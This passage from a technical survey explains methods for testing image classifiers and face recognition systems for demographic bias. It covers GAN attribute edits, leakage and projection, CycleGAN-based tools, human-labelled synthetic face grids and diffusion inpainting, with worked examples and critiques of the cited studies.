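| Heavy makeup | 1.6 | 12.4 | 19.0 / 12.3 | 4.1 / 9.8 |
| Goatee | 12.4 | 0.9 | 10.5 / 14.7 | 13.0 / 6.7 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8 | 2.2 | 12.0 / 14.7 | 8.1 / 6.8 |
| Young | 7.0 | 2.6 | 13.4 / 17.7 | 6.5 / 8.2 |

Makeup pushed the network towards "smiling" and facial hair pushed it away. Its errors on photographs follow the same pattern, which suggests that the edits revealed a real fault. The results for "Young" are less consistent, since the edit removed more "smiling" predictions than it added, yet on photographs the network missed fewer smiles on young people than on older ones. The way CelebA labels age may partly explain this. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2021), noticed that men labelled as young in CelebA look much older than women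 with the same label.

A changed output counts as a violation only if the edit left the mouth unchanged. Denton and colleagues inspected the images themselves and found that most of these edits barely changed the expression. The direction for high cheekbones did alter the mouth, so they concluded that its results could not be used to assess bias. They recommended using human raters in later work.

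### A gender edit that adds a smile

A two-dimensional example shows how much damage leakage can do. Let the smile direction be s = (1, 0) and the gender direction be g = (0.4, 0.917). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is g · s = 0.4. A face's score on an attribute is the dot product of its code with that attribute's direction. A positive gender score means a more feminine face, and a face counts as smiling if its smile score is above zero.

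Moving a code by α along g raises the gender score by α and the smile score by 0.4α. Orthogonal projection removes the part of g that points along s:

g′ = g − (g · s)s = (0, 0.917).

A move along g′ leaves the smile score unchanged. It also changes gender more slowly, by (1 − 0.4²)α = 0.84α, so the tester has to take a larger step. For an unsmiling face with a gender score of −1, the results are:

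| Edit | Smile score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 along g | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 along g′ | −0.5 | 0.68 |
| 2.38 along g′ | −0.5 | 1 |

The uncorrected edit makes the face smile. If the tester applies it to a large random sample, every face with a smile score between −0.8 and 0 starts to smile. With scores that follow a standard normal distribution, these faces make up 28.8% of the sample. A perfect smile detector would report each change correctly, but the tester would record a 29% violation rate, all of it false alarms.

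Under the same assumptions, even a much smaller cosine of 0.16 between the makeup and smile directions would turn 12.4% of unsmiling faces into smiling ones after a step of 1, and would turn no smiling faces into unsmiling ones. One-sided results like those for makeup could therefore come from leakage as easily as from a biased classifier. The evidence against the classifier is that the mouths did not change and that it made errors on real photographs.

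### Where projection fails

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced this use of projection and measured the cosines between attribute directions in a GAN trained on celebrity faces. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with an attribute classifier, and fitted a boundary for each attribute between the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. The direction from female to male had a cosine of −0.10 with smiling, 0.49 with age and 0.52 with eyeglasses. Without correction, an edit towards "male" would make many faces older and add glasses. Shen and colleagues attribute these correlations to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

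To hold several attributes fixed, the tester subtracts the projection of g onto the plane that their directions span. Age and eyeglasses have a cosine of 0.38 with each other. Based on these figures, the code must move about 2.5 instead of 2 to change gender by 2 with both held fixed. Shen and colleagues found that faces more than about 5 from the boundary no longer looked like the same person, so longer edits are riskier.

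The boundaries are also only approximately flat. The gender boundary correctly separated 98.7% of clear-cut faces but only 84.2% of all generated faces, so a code can cross it without the face visibly changing sex, and a face can visibly change sex without its code crossing the boundary.

Projection can fail completely even when the directions look independent. StyleGAN, a later face generator, first converts each random code into a second code, and attributes are usually easier to separate in the space of these second codes. But Shen and colleagues found an age direction in that space that added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. Projection had almost nothing to subtract, so the glasses stayed. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't prove that an edit changes only the intended attribute, and the tester still has to look at the pictures. *InterFaceGAN*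 (2020), the longer version of the paper, adds that projection requires each attribute to occupy its own part of the space.

An attribute like gender may also need more than one direction. *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space* (2022) points out that people disagree about whether hairstyle distinguishes men from women, and gives each attribute several directions that change the face in different ways. If a tester uses a single direction, the people who labelled the training photographs have already decided such questions.

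Ramaswamy and colleagues turned projection into a formula that reverses the protected attribute's score exactly and holds a chosen target score fixed. With b for the offset of the gender boundary from the origin, the new code is

z′ = z − 2 · (g · z + b) / (1 − (g · s)²) · (g − (g · s)s).

With b = 0, this gives the last row of the table above. Ramaswamy and colleagues used such pairs to train fairer classifiers, but one of their measurements is also relevant to testing. When they edited faces to look masculine while keeping arched eyebrows, a combination found in 2.3% of the training photographs, an ordinary eyebrow classifier's score changed by 0.41. For feminine faces without arched eyebrows, which make up 33.7% of the photographs, it changed by 0.094. They suggest that the classifier may make more errors on rare combinations, or that the generator may fail to preserve the eyebrows. If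 the generator is the cause, leakage would be worst for people with rare combinations of attributes, whom a fairness test most needs to cover.

### The Fader network

An attribute direction has to be found after the GAN has mixed the attributes together. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) instead separated the attribute during training. Its encoder E turns a photograph x into a code, and its decoder D rebuilds the photograph from that code and the attribute's value y, which is 0 or 1. ImageCFGen later separated the code from the attributes in a similar way.

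Training only to rebuild photographs would not work. The code would already contain the person's sex, the decoder would ignore y, and changing y would do nothing. Lample and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that predicts y from the code, and trained the encoder to defeat it. The encoder and decoder minimise

average of ‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | E(x)),

where P is the discriminator's estimated probability. The second term rewards codes from which the discriminator predicts the wrong value. If the code reveals nothing about sex, the decoder can rebuild the photograph only by using y. After training, the user can set y to intermediate values, like a fader on a mixing desk. A large λ makes the pictures blurry, and a small one leaves the dial with little effect.

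How well this works depends on the attribute. Lample and colleagues asked people whether pictures were real photographs and whether the new attribute was visible:

| Edit | Judged real (%) | Real photographs judged real (%) | New attribute recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or close mouth | 79.0 | 92.6 | 66.2 |
| Add or remove smile | 31.4 | 87.0 | 97.1 |
| Add or remove glasses | 45.3 | 88.6 | 76.6 |

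The raters saw images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are small enough to hide some defects. They did not rate gender changes or whether the person remained recognisable.

### Gender Slopes

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) used a Fader network to test four commercial image-labelling services: Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai. They searched for pictures of people in 129 occupations, collected 64,500 images, and made more than 300,000 edited versions that varied gender or race.

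Two changes to the method reduced leakage. The program pasted only the edited facial skin back into the picture, so hair, clothes and background stayed the same. The network also had separate controls for correlated attributes such as age and smiling, which were held constant. The test therefore measures the effect of facial features alone. However, the edits can produce unusual combinations, such as a masculine face with a woman's hairstyle, and a service might react to the mismatch.

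For gender, Joo and Kärkkäinen set the dial a to seven evenly spaced values from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine). Training had covered only −1 to 1, so the outer values exaggerate the attribute. For each label, such as "nurse", they then computed a slope:

1. Find y_k, the share of images at dial setting k that receive the label.
2. Divide it by the share at the neutral setting, y_c, to get z_k = y_k / y_c.
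3. Fit a straight line to z_k against a by least squares. Its gradient is the slope.

The oracle is a slope of zero. Suppose a service labels 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% of the images "scientist" at settings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The relative frequencies then run from 0.8 to 1.2, and the slope is 0.1.

Comparing only the images at −1 and 1 would show that some labels changed, but not whether the cause was the person's apparent gender or a blemish in one of the pictures. Random blemishes would rarely produce a steady rise across all settings. The slope's sign also shows which gender a label is more associated with, and its size lets the tester compare common labels with rare ones.

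The table gives slopes for several occupations. Joo and Kärkkäinen listed only slopes steeper than 0.03 with p < 0.001, and a dash means the label is not on that service's list.

| Label | Amazon | Google | IBM | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.031 | −0.073 | −0.046 | – |
| Secretary | – | −0.140 | – | −0.273 |
| Scientist | – | – | 0.254 | 0.070 |
| Engineer | – | 0.038 | – | – |
| Attorney | 0.113 | – | – | – |

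If the response is roughly a straight line, IBM's slope for "scientist" means its service applied the label about three times as often to the most masculine versions as to the most feminine ones. Google's slope for "nurse" means its service applied that label about a third more often to the most feminine versions than to the most masculine ones.

The services' labels generally varied less with race. Clarifai more often labeled lighter, more European-looking faces "beautiful" (0.074), and Google more often labeled them "beauty" (0.06). Joo and Kärkkäinen think the services may have learned such associations from pictures on the web, since 86% of the nurses in their image searches were women. That is plausible, but they had no access to the services' training data.

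A slope can still be misleading. It is zero if a label is most common at the neutral setting and equally rare at both ends, even though the output depends on the dial. Opposite reactions on different people also cancel out. Leakage is harder to rule out than random blemishes, because an unintended trait that changes gradually with the dial also produces a steady slope. IBM's label "woman orator" may be an example. It had a slope of −0.69 in the race test, meaning that it became more common as faces looked more African American. A race edit should not change whether someone is a woman, so the edit may also have altered apparent gender. The response also cannot have been linear, because a straight line with that slope would have reached a negative frequency at the European end.

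### Translation with CycleGAN

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. It needs a collection of each kind but no matching pairs, which suits fairness testing.

Let A be a set of photographs of men and B a set of photographs of women. One network, T_AB, translates from A to B, and another, T_BA, translates back. Each set also has a discriminator, D_A or D_B. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, built their testing tool DeepFAIT on this design, with a loss of three kinds of terms:

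- **Adversarial:** L_GAN(T_AB) = average of log D_B(b) + average of log(1 − D_B(T_AB(a))), with a matching term for T_BA. It rewards translated men who look like real photographs of women.
- **Cycle:** L_cyc = average of ‖T_BA(T_AB(a)) − a‖ + average of ‖T_AB(T_BA(b)) − b‖. It rewards translations that the other network can undo.
- **Identity:** L_ide = average of ‖T_AB(a) − a‖ + average of ‖T_BA(b) − b‖. It penalises any change to the picture.

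The total is

L = L_GAN(T_AB) + L_GAN(T_BA) + 5 L_ide + 10 L_cyc.

The translators minimise it and the discriminators maximise it. (Zhang and colleagues print the cycle term without subtracting the original picture, which would reward blank images. The version here follows Zhu and colleagues.)

With the adversarial terms alone, any convincing picture of a woman would count as a translation of any picture of a man. The cycle term forces the translation to preserve enough information to recover the original, but it doesn't require the two pictures to match in everything except gender. A network could satisfy the cycle term by turning every smiling man into an unsmiling woman, and back again. The identity term discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out.

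Minimizing the adversarial loss terms can even require leakage. If 60% of the women in the training photographs smile but only 40% of the men do, men translated into women fully match the real women only when 60% of them smile, so some must gain a smile. Zhang and colleagues held gender constant when training the race translator and race constant when training the gender translator, but this doesn't balance smiles, makeup or lighting between the groups.

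### DeepFAIT

DeepFAIT changes the apparent gender or race of the person in a photograph and reports a fairness violation if a network's prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues used it to test VGG-16, which recognises which of 2,622 public figures a photograph shows, and ResNet-50, which places a face in one of nine age groups.

This oracle is reasonable for age but doubtful for recognising people. A photograph of an actor edited to look like a woman arguably no longer shows that actor, so a recogniser that gives another name may not be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CycleGAN can change features that identify a person, as well as the lighting.

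DeepFAIT also looks inside the network for fairness-related neurons. For each neuron, it measures how much the activation differs between the two halves of every pair. It then compares the pairs on which the network's answer changed with those on which it did not, using the Kruskal–Wallis test. The program ranks all N differences from smallest to largest, adds up the ranks R₀ and R₁ in the two groups of n₀ and n₁ pairs, and computes

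H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · (R₀²/n₀ + R₁²/n₁) − 3(N + 1).

Suppose the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three unchanged pairs and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three changed pairs. The rank sums are 6 and 15, and H is 3.86. The cutoff at the 5% level is 3.84, so the neuron counts as fairness-related, though six pairs are far too few for that cutoff to be accurate.

With thousands of pairs, the test excludes few neurons. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, 3,471 of 4,096 neurons passed for race and 3,272 for gender, and in one earlier layer all 512 passed for race. About 205 of 4,096 unrelated neurons would pass by chance. The size of H is more informative because most values are low and a few are very high. The maximum in the last hidden layer is 9,309 for race and 646 for gender. Even a high value shows only that a neuron's activation changes more when the answer changes, which is expected near the output.

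### What the adequacy scores measure

Software testers often measure how much of a program a set of tests exercises, for instance by the share of its code that runs. DeepFAIT has five such adequacy metrics for pairs of faces. Three compare the fairness-related neurons of a whole layer: the Tanimoto coefficient (the number of neurons active for both faces divided by the number active for either), the cosine similarity of the activations, and the Spearman correlation of their ranks. The other two are the absolute difference and the ratio between a single neuron's activations for the two faces, calculated for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons in a layer.

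DeepFAIT divides the range of each metric into 1,000 bins. The coverage is the percentage of bins that contain at least one pair, so a set scores highly if its pairs range from very similar to very different inside the network. For gender and VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues found the following coverage in the last hidden layer, where a fair pair is one on which the answer stayed the same:

| Metric | 10,000 fair pairs | With unfair pairs from the original data | With 10,000 newly generated unfair pairs |
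|---|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto | 69.5 | 78.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine | 61.0 | 78.6 | 87.1 |
| Spearman | 34.3 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| Absolute difference | 31.0 | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| Ratio | 37.5 | 49.2 | 47.8 |

They conclude that the metrics can identify discrimination. However, adding pairs to a set can never lower its coverage, and the sets in the last two columns are larger than the first. A sound comparison would add the same number of fair pairs. The program also made the new unfair pairs from fair ones, by adding the same small disturbance to both faces until the answers differed. Zhang and colleagues note that this moves the images towards the network's decision boundary, where any slight difference between two pictures can change the answer.

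The second piece of evidence comes from 40 altered copies of VGG-16, on which between 64.37% and 89.10% of pairs were fair. Copies with higher coverage on the three layer metrics were fairer, with correlations of at least 0.85. For the two single-neuron metrics, the correlations were negative, at −0.69 and −0.90. Every copy received 10,000 fair pairs, so these correlations concern differences between networks. They don't show that a set of tests with higher coverage finds more unfairness in a given network. All 40 copies also derive from the same network.

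The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from repairing ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 10% of the generated unfair images, chosen either at random or evenly across the range of a metric. Choosing by cosine similarity improved fairness by 5.15% more than random choice for race and by 4.08% more for gender. Choosing by Spearman correlation also helped, but choosing by the Tanimoto coefficient did worse than random choice, by 1.16% for race and 1.73% for gender. A spread of cosine similarities seems useful for picking training images, but testers have no good reason yet to treat a higher DeepFAIT score as a sign of a better test.

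## Matched grids of synthetic faces labelled by people

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had people label every generated face to detect and correct for attribute leakage. The method was part of their broader argument that testers should measure bias by experiment rather than observation.

In an observational study, researchers collect photographs of real people, sort them into groups and compare error rates. In an experiment, they change one attribute and hold the others fixed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a well-known observational study of three commercial services that classify faces as male or female. Its test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three services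 was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

### The argument for experiments

Balakrishnan and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about causes from such figures. Their argument has these steps:

1. People measure bias to learn whether a protected attribute changes a system's output, and to decide how to repair the system.
2. Both are questions about causes.
3. In photographs collected from the world, protected attributes are correlated with other traits, such as hair length, that may also affect the output.
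4. A difference in error rates between groups therefore doesn't show which trait caused it, or whether the fault lies in the system or in the choice of photographs.
5. Changing one attribute while holding the others fixed does show the cause, which is why medicine and the social sciences rely on experiments.
6. Face generators and human labels now make such experiments possible for image systems.
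7. Testers should therefore measure bias by experiment.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute. Step 1 is incomplete, because people also measure bias to find out how often a system fails members of a group, which requires no knowledge of causes. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that observational studies provide this information for the population tested. They add that the results may not apply to other populations, since middle-aged politicians from Scandinavia and Africa do not represent a population such as that of the United States.

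They also go too far in claiming that experimental results hold for any population because the effect of an attribute is a property of the system. Their results show that the difference in errors between the sexes varies with age, so an average effect of gender depends on the ages of the faces in the test.

### Building a transect

A transect is a grid of generated faces in which a different attribute changes along each axis. Balakrishnan and colleagues built theirs as follows:

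1. **Sample.** Draw 5,000 random codes and generate a face from each with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs from the website Flickr.
2. **Label.** Have five people rate each face for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looks.
3. **Fit.** For each attribute j, fit a hyperplane n_j · z + b_j = 0 to the ratings, where n_j is the attribute direction. The left side is the score of the code z.
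4. **Project.** Take a new code and move it to a point z₀ where the hyperplanes for gender, skin colour and hair length intersect, so that all three scores are zero.
5. **Step through the grid.** Choose two scores for each of the three attributes and generate a face for every combination.
6. **Label again.** Have five people rate each of the resulting faces for all eight characteristics.

In the fourth step, the program projects the code onto one hyperplane at a time, using

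z ← z − (n_j · z + b_j) n_j.

Projecting the code onto the gender hyperplane can move it off the hair-length hyperplane, so the program repeats the cycle of projections. If the cosine between two directions is 0.6, each cycle reduces the remaining distance to 36% of what it was, and less than 1% is left after five cycles. In the experiments, fewer than 50 cycles were enough. The rest of the code can still vary, so different transects show different-looking people.

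The code for each face in the grid is

z = z₀ + Σ c_k v_k / (v_k · n_k),

where c_k is the chosen score for attribute k. The vector v_k has length 1 and is at right angles to the directions of all the other attributes, a correction like the projection described for GAN edits. Dividing by v_k · n_k makes the score come out at exactly c_k. Without the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

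A transect contains eight faces, one for each combination of two skin colours, two hair lengths and two genders. For each of these attributes, four pairs of faces are meant to differ only in that attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 transects, then removed faces that looked likely to be fake or that raters could not clearly place in one of the intended categories, which left 5,713 of the 8,000 faces. They also removed children and teenagers to make the set comparable with the parliamentarians, which left 5,335.

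This filtering makes the categories clear, but it removes faces of ambiguous gender, on which a gender classifier may well be least reliable. It also leaves many grids incomplete, so the analysis compares groups of faces rather than only the matched pairs.

### Why people supply the labels

Labelling the first 5,000 faces with an existing classifier would be cheaper, but it could introduce the kind of bias the test is supposed to detect. For example, if the classifier treats short hair as a sign of masculinity, its labels will mix hair length into the gender direction.

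The second round of labels is necessary because a generator does not always produce what the tester intended. In one transect, people saw a man in an image generated to show a woman. Earlier tests, such as the one by Denton and colleagues, relied on the generator to change one attribute at a time. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead counted a classifier's answer as an error when it disagreed with the gender that people saw.

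A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so it has no gender identity that could be mislabelled. Balakrishnan and colleagues use "gender" to mean a casual observer's report of how the face looks, much as people see the Venus de Milo as female although it is marble. Raters mostly agreed, and the median standard deviation of their ratings was about a tenth of the scale for most attributes. The two rounds required 13,000 × 8 × 5 = 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

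If the human raters and the classifier share a bias, the test can't detect it, even when the raters agree with each other. For example, if both tend to see short-haired women as men, the classifier's answer matches the label and counts as correct.

### Adjusting for leftover differences

Even with corrected directions, the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Covariate adjustment uses the labels to separate the two effects. In its simplest form, the tester fits a linear regression,

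e_i = β₀ + Σ β_j x_ij + ε_i,

where e_i is the classifier's error on face i, x_ij is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and ε_i is noise. The coefficient β_j estimates how much attribute j changes the error when the other labelled attributes stay the same.

Suppose a classifier has these error rates on men:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-shaven | 8% | 11% |
| Bearded | 2% | 5% |

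If 20% of the short-haired men and 70% of the long-haired men have beards, the overall error rate is 6.8% for both groups, so hair length seems not to matter. The regression compares men with the same facial hair and recovers the true difference of 3 percentage points. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that added beards hid a similar effect in their raw error rates for men.

The adjustment gives a causal effect only under three conditions:

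- A linear model must fit reasonably well.
- The model must include every relevant attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues found too late that the generator tended to add earrings when it made dark-skinned faces look female. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, but nobody had labelled them.
- The model must leave out anything that the attribute under study influences. Otherwise, part of the attribute's effect will appear under another name.

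Their own regression arguably breaks the last condition for gender, because it controls for beards and makeup. Its gender coefficient therefore measures the effect of looking male or female apart from those traits. This measure suits a test of causal fairness but not one of counterfactual fairness.

### The comparison with the parliamentarians

The systems under test were two gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues had trained themselves, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection of photographs designed to be more balanced. They avoided commercial services, which can change without notice. On their own replica of the parliamentarian set, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the synthetic faces, the pattern was different:

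| Attribute | Parliamentarians | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin colour | Most errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent effect |
| Hair length | Too few examples of some combinations | More errors on short-haired women, little difference for men |
| Age | Adults only | Fewer errors on young to middle-aged adults |
| Facial hair | Not compared | One of the largest effects |

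Balakrishnan and colleagues chart the adjusted effects as logistic regression coefficients, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Facial hair has the largest coefficient, followed by gender, hair length, makeup, and then various ages and facial expressions. Skin colour is last, with a negligible effect. Each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of an error. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a 5% error rate to 12.5%, and a coefficient of 1.5 would raise it to 19%.

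The two methods lead to different repairs. An engineer relying on the results for parliamentarians would add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues, relying on their results for synthetic faces, recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as children, teenagers and possibly older people.

### Hair length does not explain everything

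Balakrishnan and colleagues think the results differ because skin colour, gender and hair length are correlated among the parliamentarians. If dark-skinned women more often have short hair, a classifier that misclassifies short-haired women will appear biased against dark skin.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, had already noticed this correlation in a close copy of the parliamentarian set. They counted 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women as short-haired. (Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost no light-skinned women in the set had short hair, so the two groups of researchers probably drew the line at different lengths.) IBM's gender classifier had the following accuracy on women in 2018:

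| | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Hair length matters here, but women with dark skin fare worse at either length. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. If both groups had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, accuracy on dark-skinned women would rise only to 84%. Hair length thus accounts for about 4 of the 15 percentage points. (The calculation is approximate, because the overall accuracies in the paper are slightly higher, at 82.5% and 98.5%.)

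Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the photographs so that no hair was visible and trained two other classifiers to work from the face alone. The gap remained. One classifier correctly classified 66% of dark-skinned women, 80% of light-skinned women and more than 90% of men. The researchers suggest that the gap comes from differences in lips, eyes and cheeks, along with the classifiers' reliance on makeup as a sign of femininity.

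To isolate the effect of skin colour, Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin in the photographs of 212 dark-skinned women and left everything else unchanged. With the more realistic of their two methods, the score from IBM's service changed by no more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 76.6% of the women. They call the effect of skin colour minimal. But the service had originally misclassified only about 37 of these women as men, and lightening the skin corrected nine of those errors, roughly a quarter. The average change in score was also statistically significant with this method, though not with the cruder one.

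Together, these experiments suggest that skin tone alone has a small effect on gender classifiers, and perhaps none on some of them. They do not show that the classifiers are equally accurate for all racial groups, because race is visible in more than skin tone. A classifier that makes more errors on certain face shapes will still misclassify some groups more often.

### What observation measures

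The real people a system classifies have correlated attributes. A service that labels a short-haired, dark-skinned woman as a man harms her even if her hair caused the error. If such errors fall mostly on dark-skinned women, Buolamwini and Gebru's figures correctly describe who is harmed, whatever the cause. An experiment on matched faces deliberately removes the correlations between attributes, so it can't measure that harm directly.

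Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest combining the effects of individual attributes, each weighted by how common the attribute is in the population, to predict disparate impact. Disparate impact here means a worse outcome for a group even when the system doesn't respond to the protected attribute itself. They did not try this on the parliamentarians, which would have been a good check of whether the effects measured on synthetic faces explain the errors on real ones.

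Observational studies can also control for correlated traits if they have enough labelled photographs. For example, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) used real photographs to trace differences in accuracy between men and women to hairstyles, makeup and face shape.

### The face recognition benchmark

Synthetic tests of face recognition have a further problem, because a recogniser decides whether two pictures show the same person. Generated faces have no real identity to check that decision against. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) solved this in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* by asking people whether two faces looked like the same person.

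The researchers started with 1,000 random faces from EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions, and selected 100 that were realistic and varied. They made six versions of each face, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then changed the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces, one attribute at a time, for a total of 10,200 images. These formed 48,000 pairs, of which 12,000 were meant to show the same person and 36,000 were meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

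Nine people rated each pair on a scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1). To obtain a consensus, Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. An average of 0.3 or less counted as the same person. For example, the ratings 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an average of 0.25, so the label is "same". The data set contains 555,000 human judgments, including ratings of single faces.

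A recogniser can fail in two ways, and the benchmark measures both:

- false non-match rate = same-person pairs it rejects / all same-person pairs
- false match rate = different-person pairs it accepts / all different-person pairs

A stricter threshold for accepting a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Liang and colleagues therefore plotted the two rates against each other at many thresholds, separately for each group.

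They tested three research models and found lower accuracy on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones. One model did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Because every group went through the same changes of pose, lighting, age and expression, differences in these factors cannot explain the gap, as they might in ordinary photographs.

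The human labels are the main uncertainty. People generally recognise faces of their own race better than others, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. If the raters were worse at telling Black or East Asian faces apart, some of the models' apparent errors would actually be labelling errors. The distributions of ratings did not differ between groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out such errors. Raters may also have relied on hair, which was often nearly identical in pictures meant to show the same person, but removing the hair from the images gave similar results.

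Liang and colleagues departed from the 2020 method in two ways. They fitted the attribute directions using race and gender labels from a classifier rather than from people, although people checked the finished faces. They also removed faces that raters found "uncanny", including men with typically feminine hairstyles. A realism check can therefore discard the rare combinations that synthetic faces are supposed to supply, though this one removed less than 3% of the pairs.

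### Later tests

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 faces from the same project to test CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text fits an image. The study compared CLIP's scores for phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" with its scores for the same phrases without the adjective. Smiling changed the results more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Researchers who ignore expression when studying bias could therefore mistake the effect of a smile for an effect of age.

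Hausladen and colleagues also found that CLIP's judgments of Black women changed with age in an unusual way. The pattern did not appear in two collections of real photographs. They think uncontrolled differences between the photographs hid it. The pattern could instead be an artefact of the generated faces, which differed slightly in brightness between groups. However, six standard measures of CLIP's responses gave similar values for the synthetic and real faces.

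Human labelling limits how many attributes a tester can cover. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) replaced most of it in *CounterFace* with automatic checks that the intended attribute had changed, that the other listed attributes had not, and that the picture had no visible defects. They kept 11,821 of 144,000 candidate pairs, covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. In a follow-up study of 1,583 pairs, people found that 96.9% still showed the same person but only 84.04% met all the requirements, so about one pair in six could produce a misleading result. All six recognition systems they tested, two of them commercial, did worse when something such as a face mask covered part of the face, and the size of the drop varied between groups.

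Observational testing now requires less labelling by hand as well. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services on recent photographs from web searches for people's names. They used the services' own scores to find the largest group of matching faces for each name, and assumed that group showed the named person. These labels agreed with human ones for about 99.5% of pictures of celebrities and 97.8% of pictures of Olympic athletes. If most of the services make the same error, it could still end up in the labels.

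Amazon's and Verigram's services had markedly higher error rates on Asian women in the celebrity photographs, but the pattern of bias was different in the athlete photographs. Knott and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias probably comes from the photographs, which supports the 2020 argument about confounding. They still recommend using both observational and experimental tests. Perona, a coauthor, helped develop the synthetic benchmarks.

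## Diffusion models and instruction-driven photo editing

A tester who uses a GAN must find an attribute direction or train a translator before making the first test image. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DILLEMA* that each new kind of change, such as turning sunny scenes into rainy ones, needs its own photographs and training. A diffusion model already trained on captioned pictures can make many such changes without further training, because the tester describes them in words. DILLEMA, a tool for testing accuracy rather than fairness, captions a photograph, uses a language model to change a detail of the caption (a yellow bird becomes a blue one), and generates a new picture that follows the outlines of the original. Human raters judged that more than 99.7% of the new pictures made from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, still showed the labelled object.

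Diffusion models have two further advantages for fairness tests. They can confine a change to one region of an image, and they can edit real photographs of whole scenes, whereas most GAN tests used close-up faces.

### Inpainting

Inpainting repaints one region of a picture. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The tester supplies a picture x₀, a text prompt, and a mask m that is 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere.
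2. The program starts from random noise.
3. The network removes a little of the noise, guided by the prompt.
4. The program overwrites everything outside the mask with the original picture, noised to the same level: x_t ← m · x_t + (1 − m) · (√(a_t) · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε).
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no noise is left.

The network works with the true surroundings at every step, so the new region usually blends in. Other versions give the network the mask and the surroundings as extra inputs.

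A mask limits edits to one area of a picture, but anything inside that area can change. In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots, masked the whole person in each, and repainted them four times with prompts such as "a photo of the face of a Black firefighter". They started from generated pictures partly because inpainting worked better on them than on real photographs. They kept the four versions of a person only if a race classifier agreed with all four labels, which left 24,000 images. Crowdworkers who reviewed 4,000 of these reported no obvious defects in the person in 85.1% of their answers and named the intended race in 91.0%.

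The test required three versions of CLIP and a similar model called FLAVA to choose the right occupation from a list of eight similar ones. Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for pictures of Black people than for pictures labelled Caucasian, and 3.2 points lower each for East Asian and Indian people. The CLIP models were 10 to 24 points less accurate on Black doctors, whom they often labelled physician assistants. Some of the errors could be false alarms, because the mask covered the clothes too, so the program repainted the white coat and stethoscope along with the face, and sometimes changed the person's apparent gender. Lui and colleagues inspected small samples of misclassified pictures and found that most looked similar to the correctly classified ones. They also repeated the test with the gender fixed in the prompt, and the models' fairness ranking stayed the same.

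### Editing by instruction

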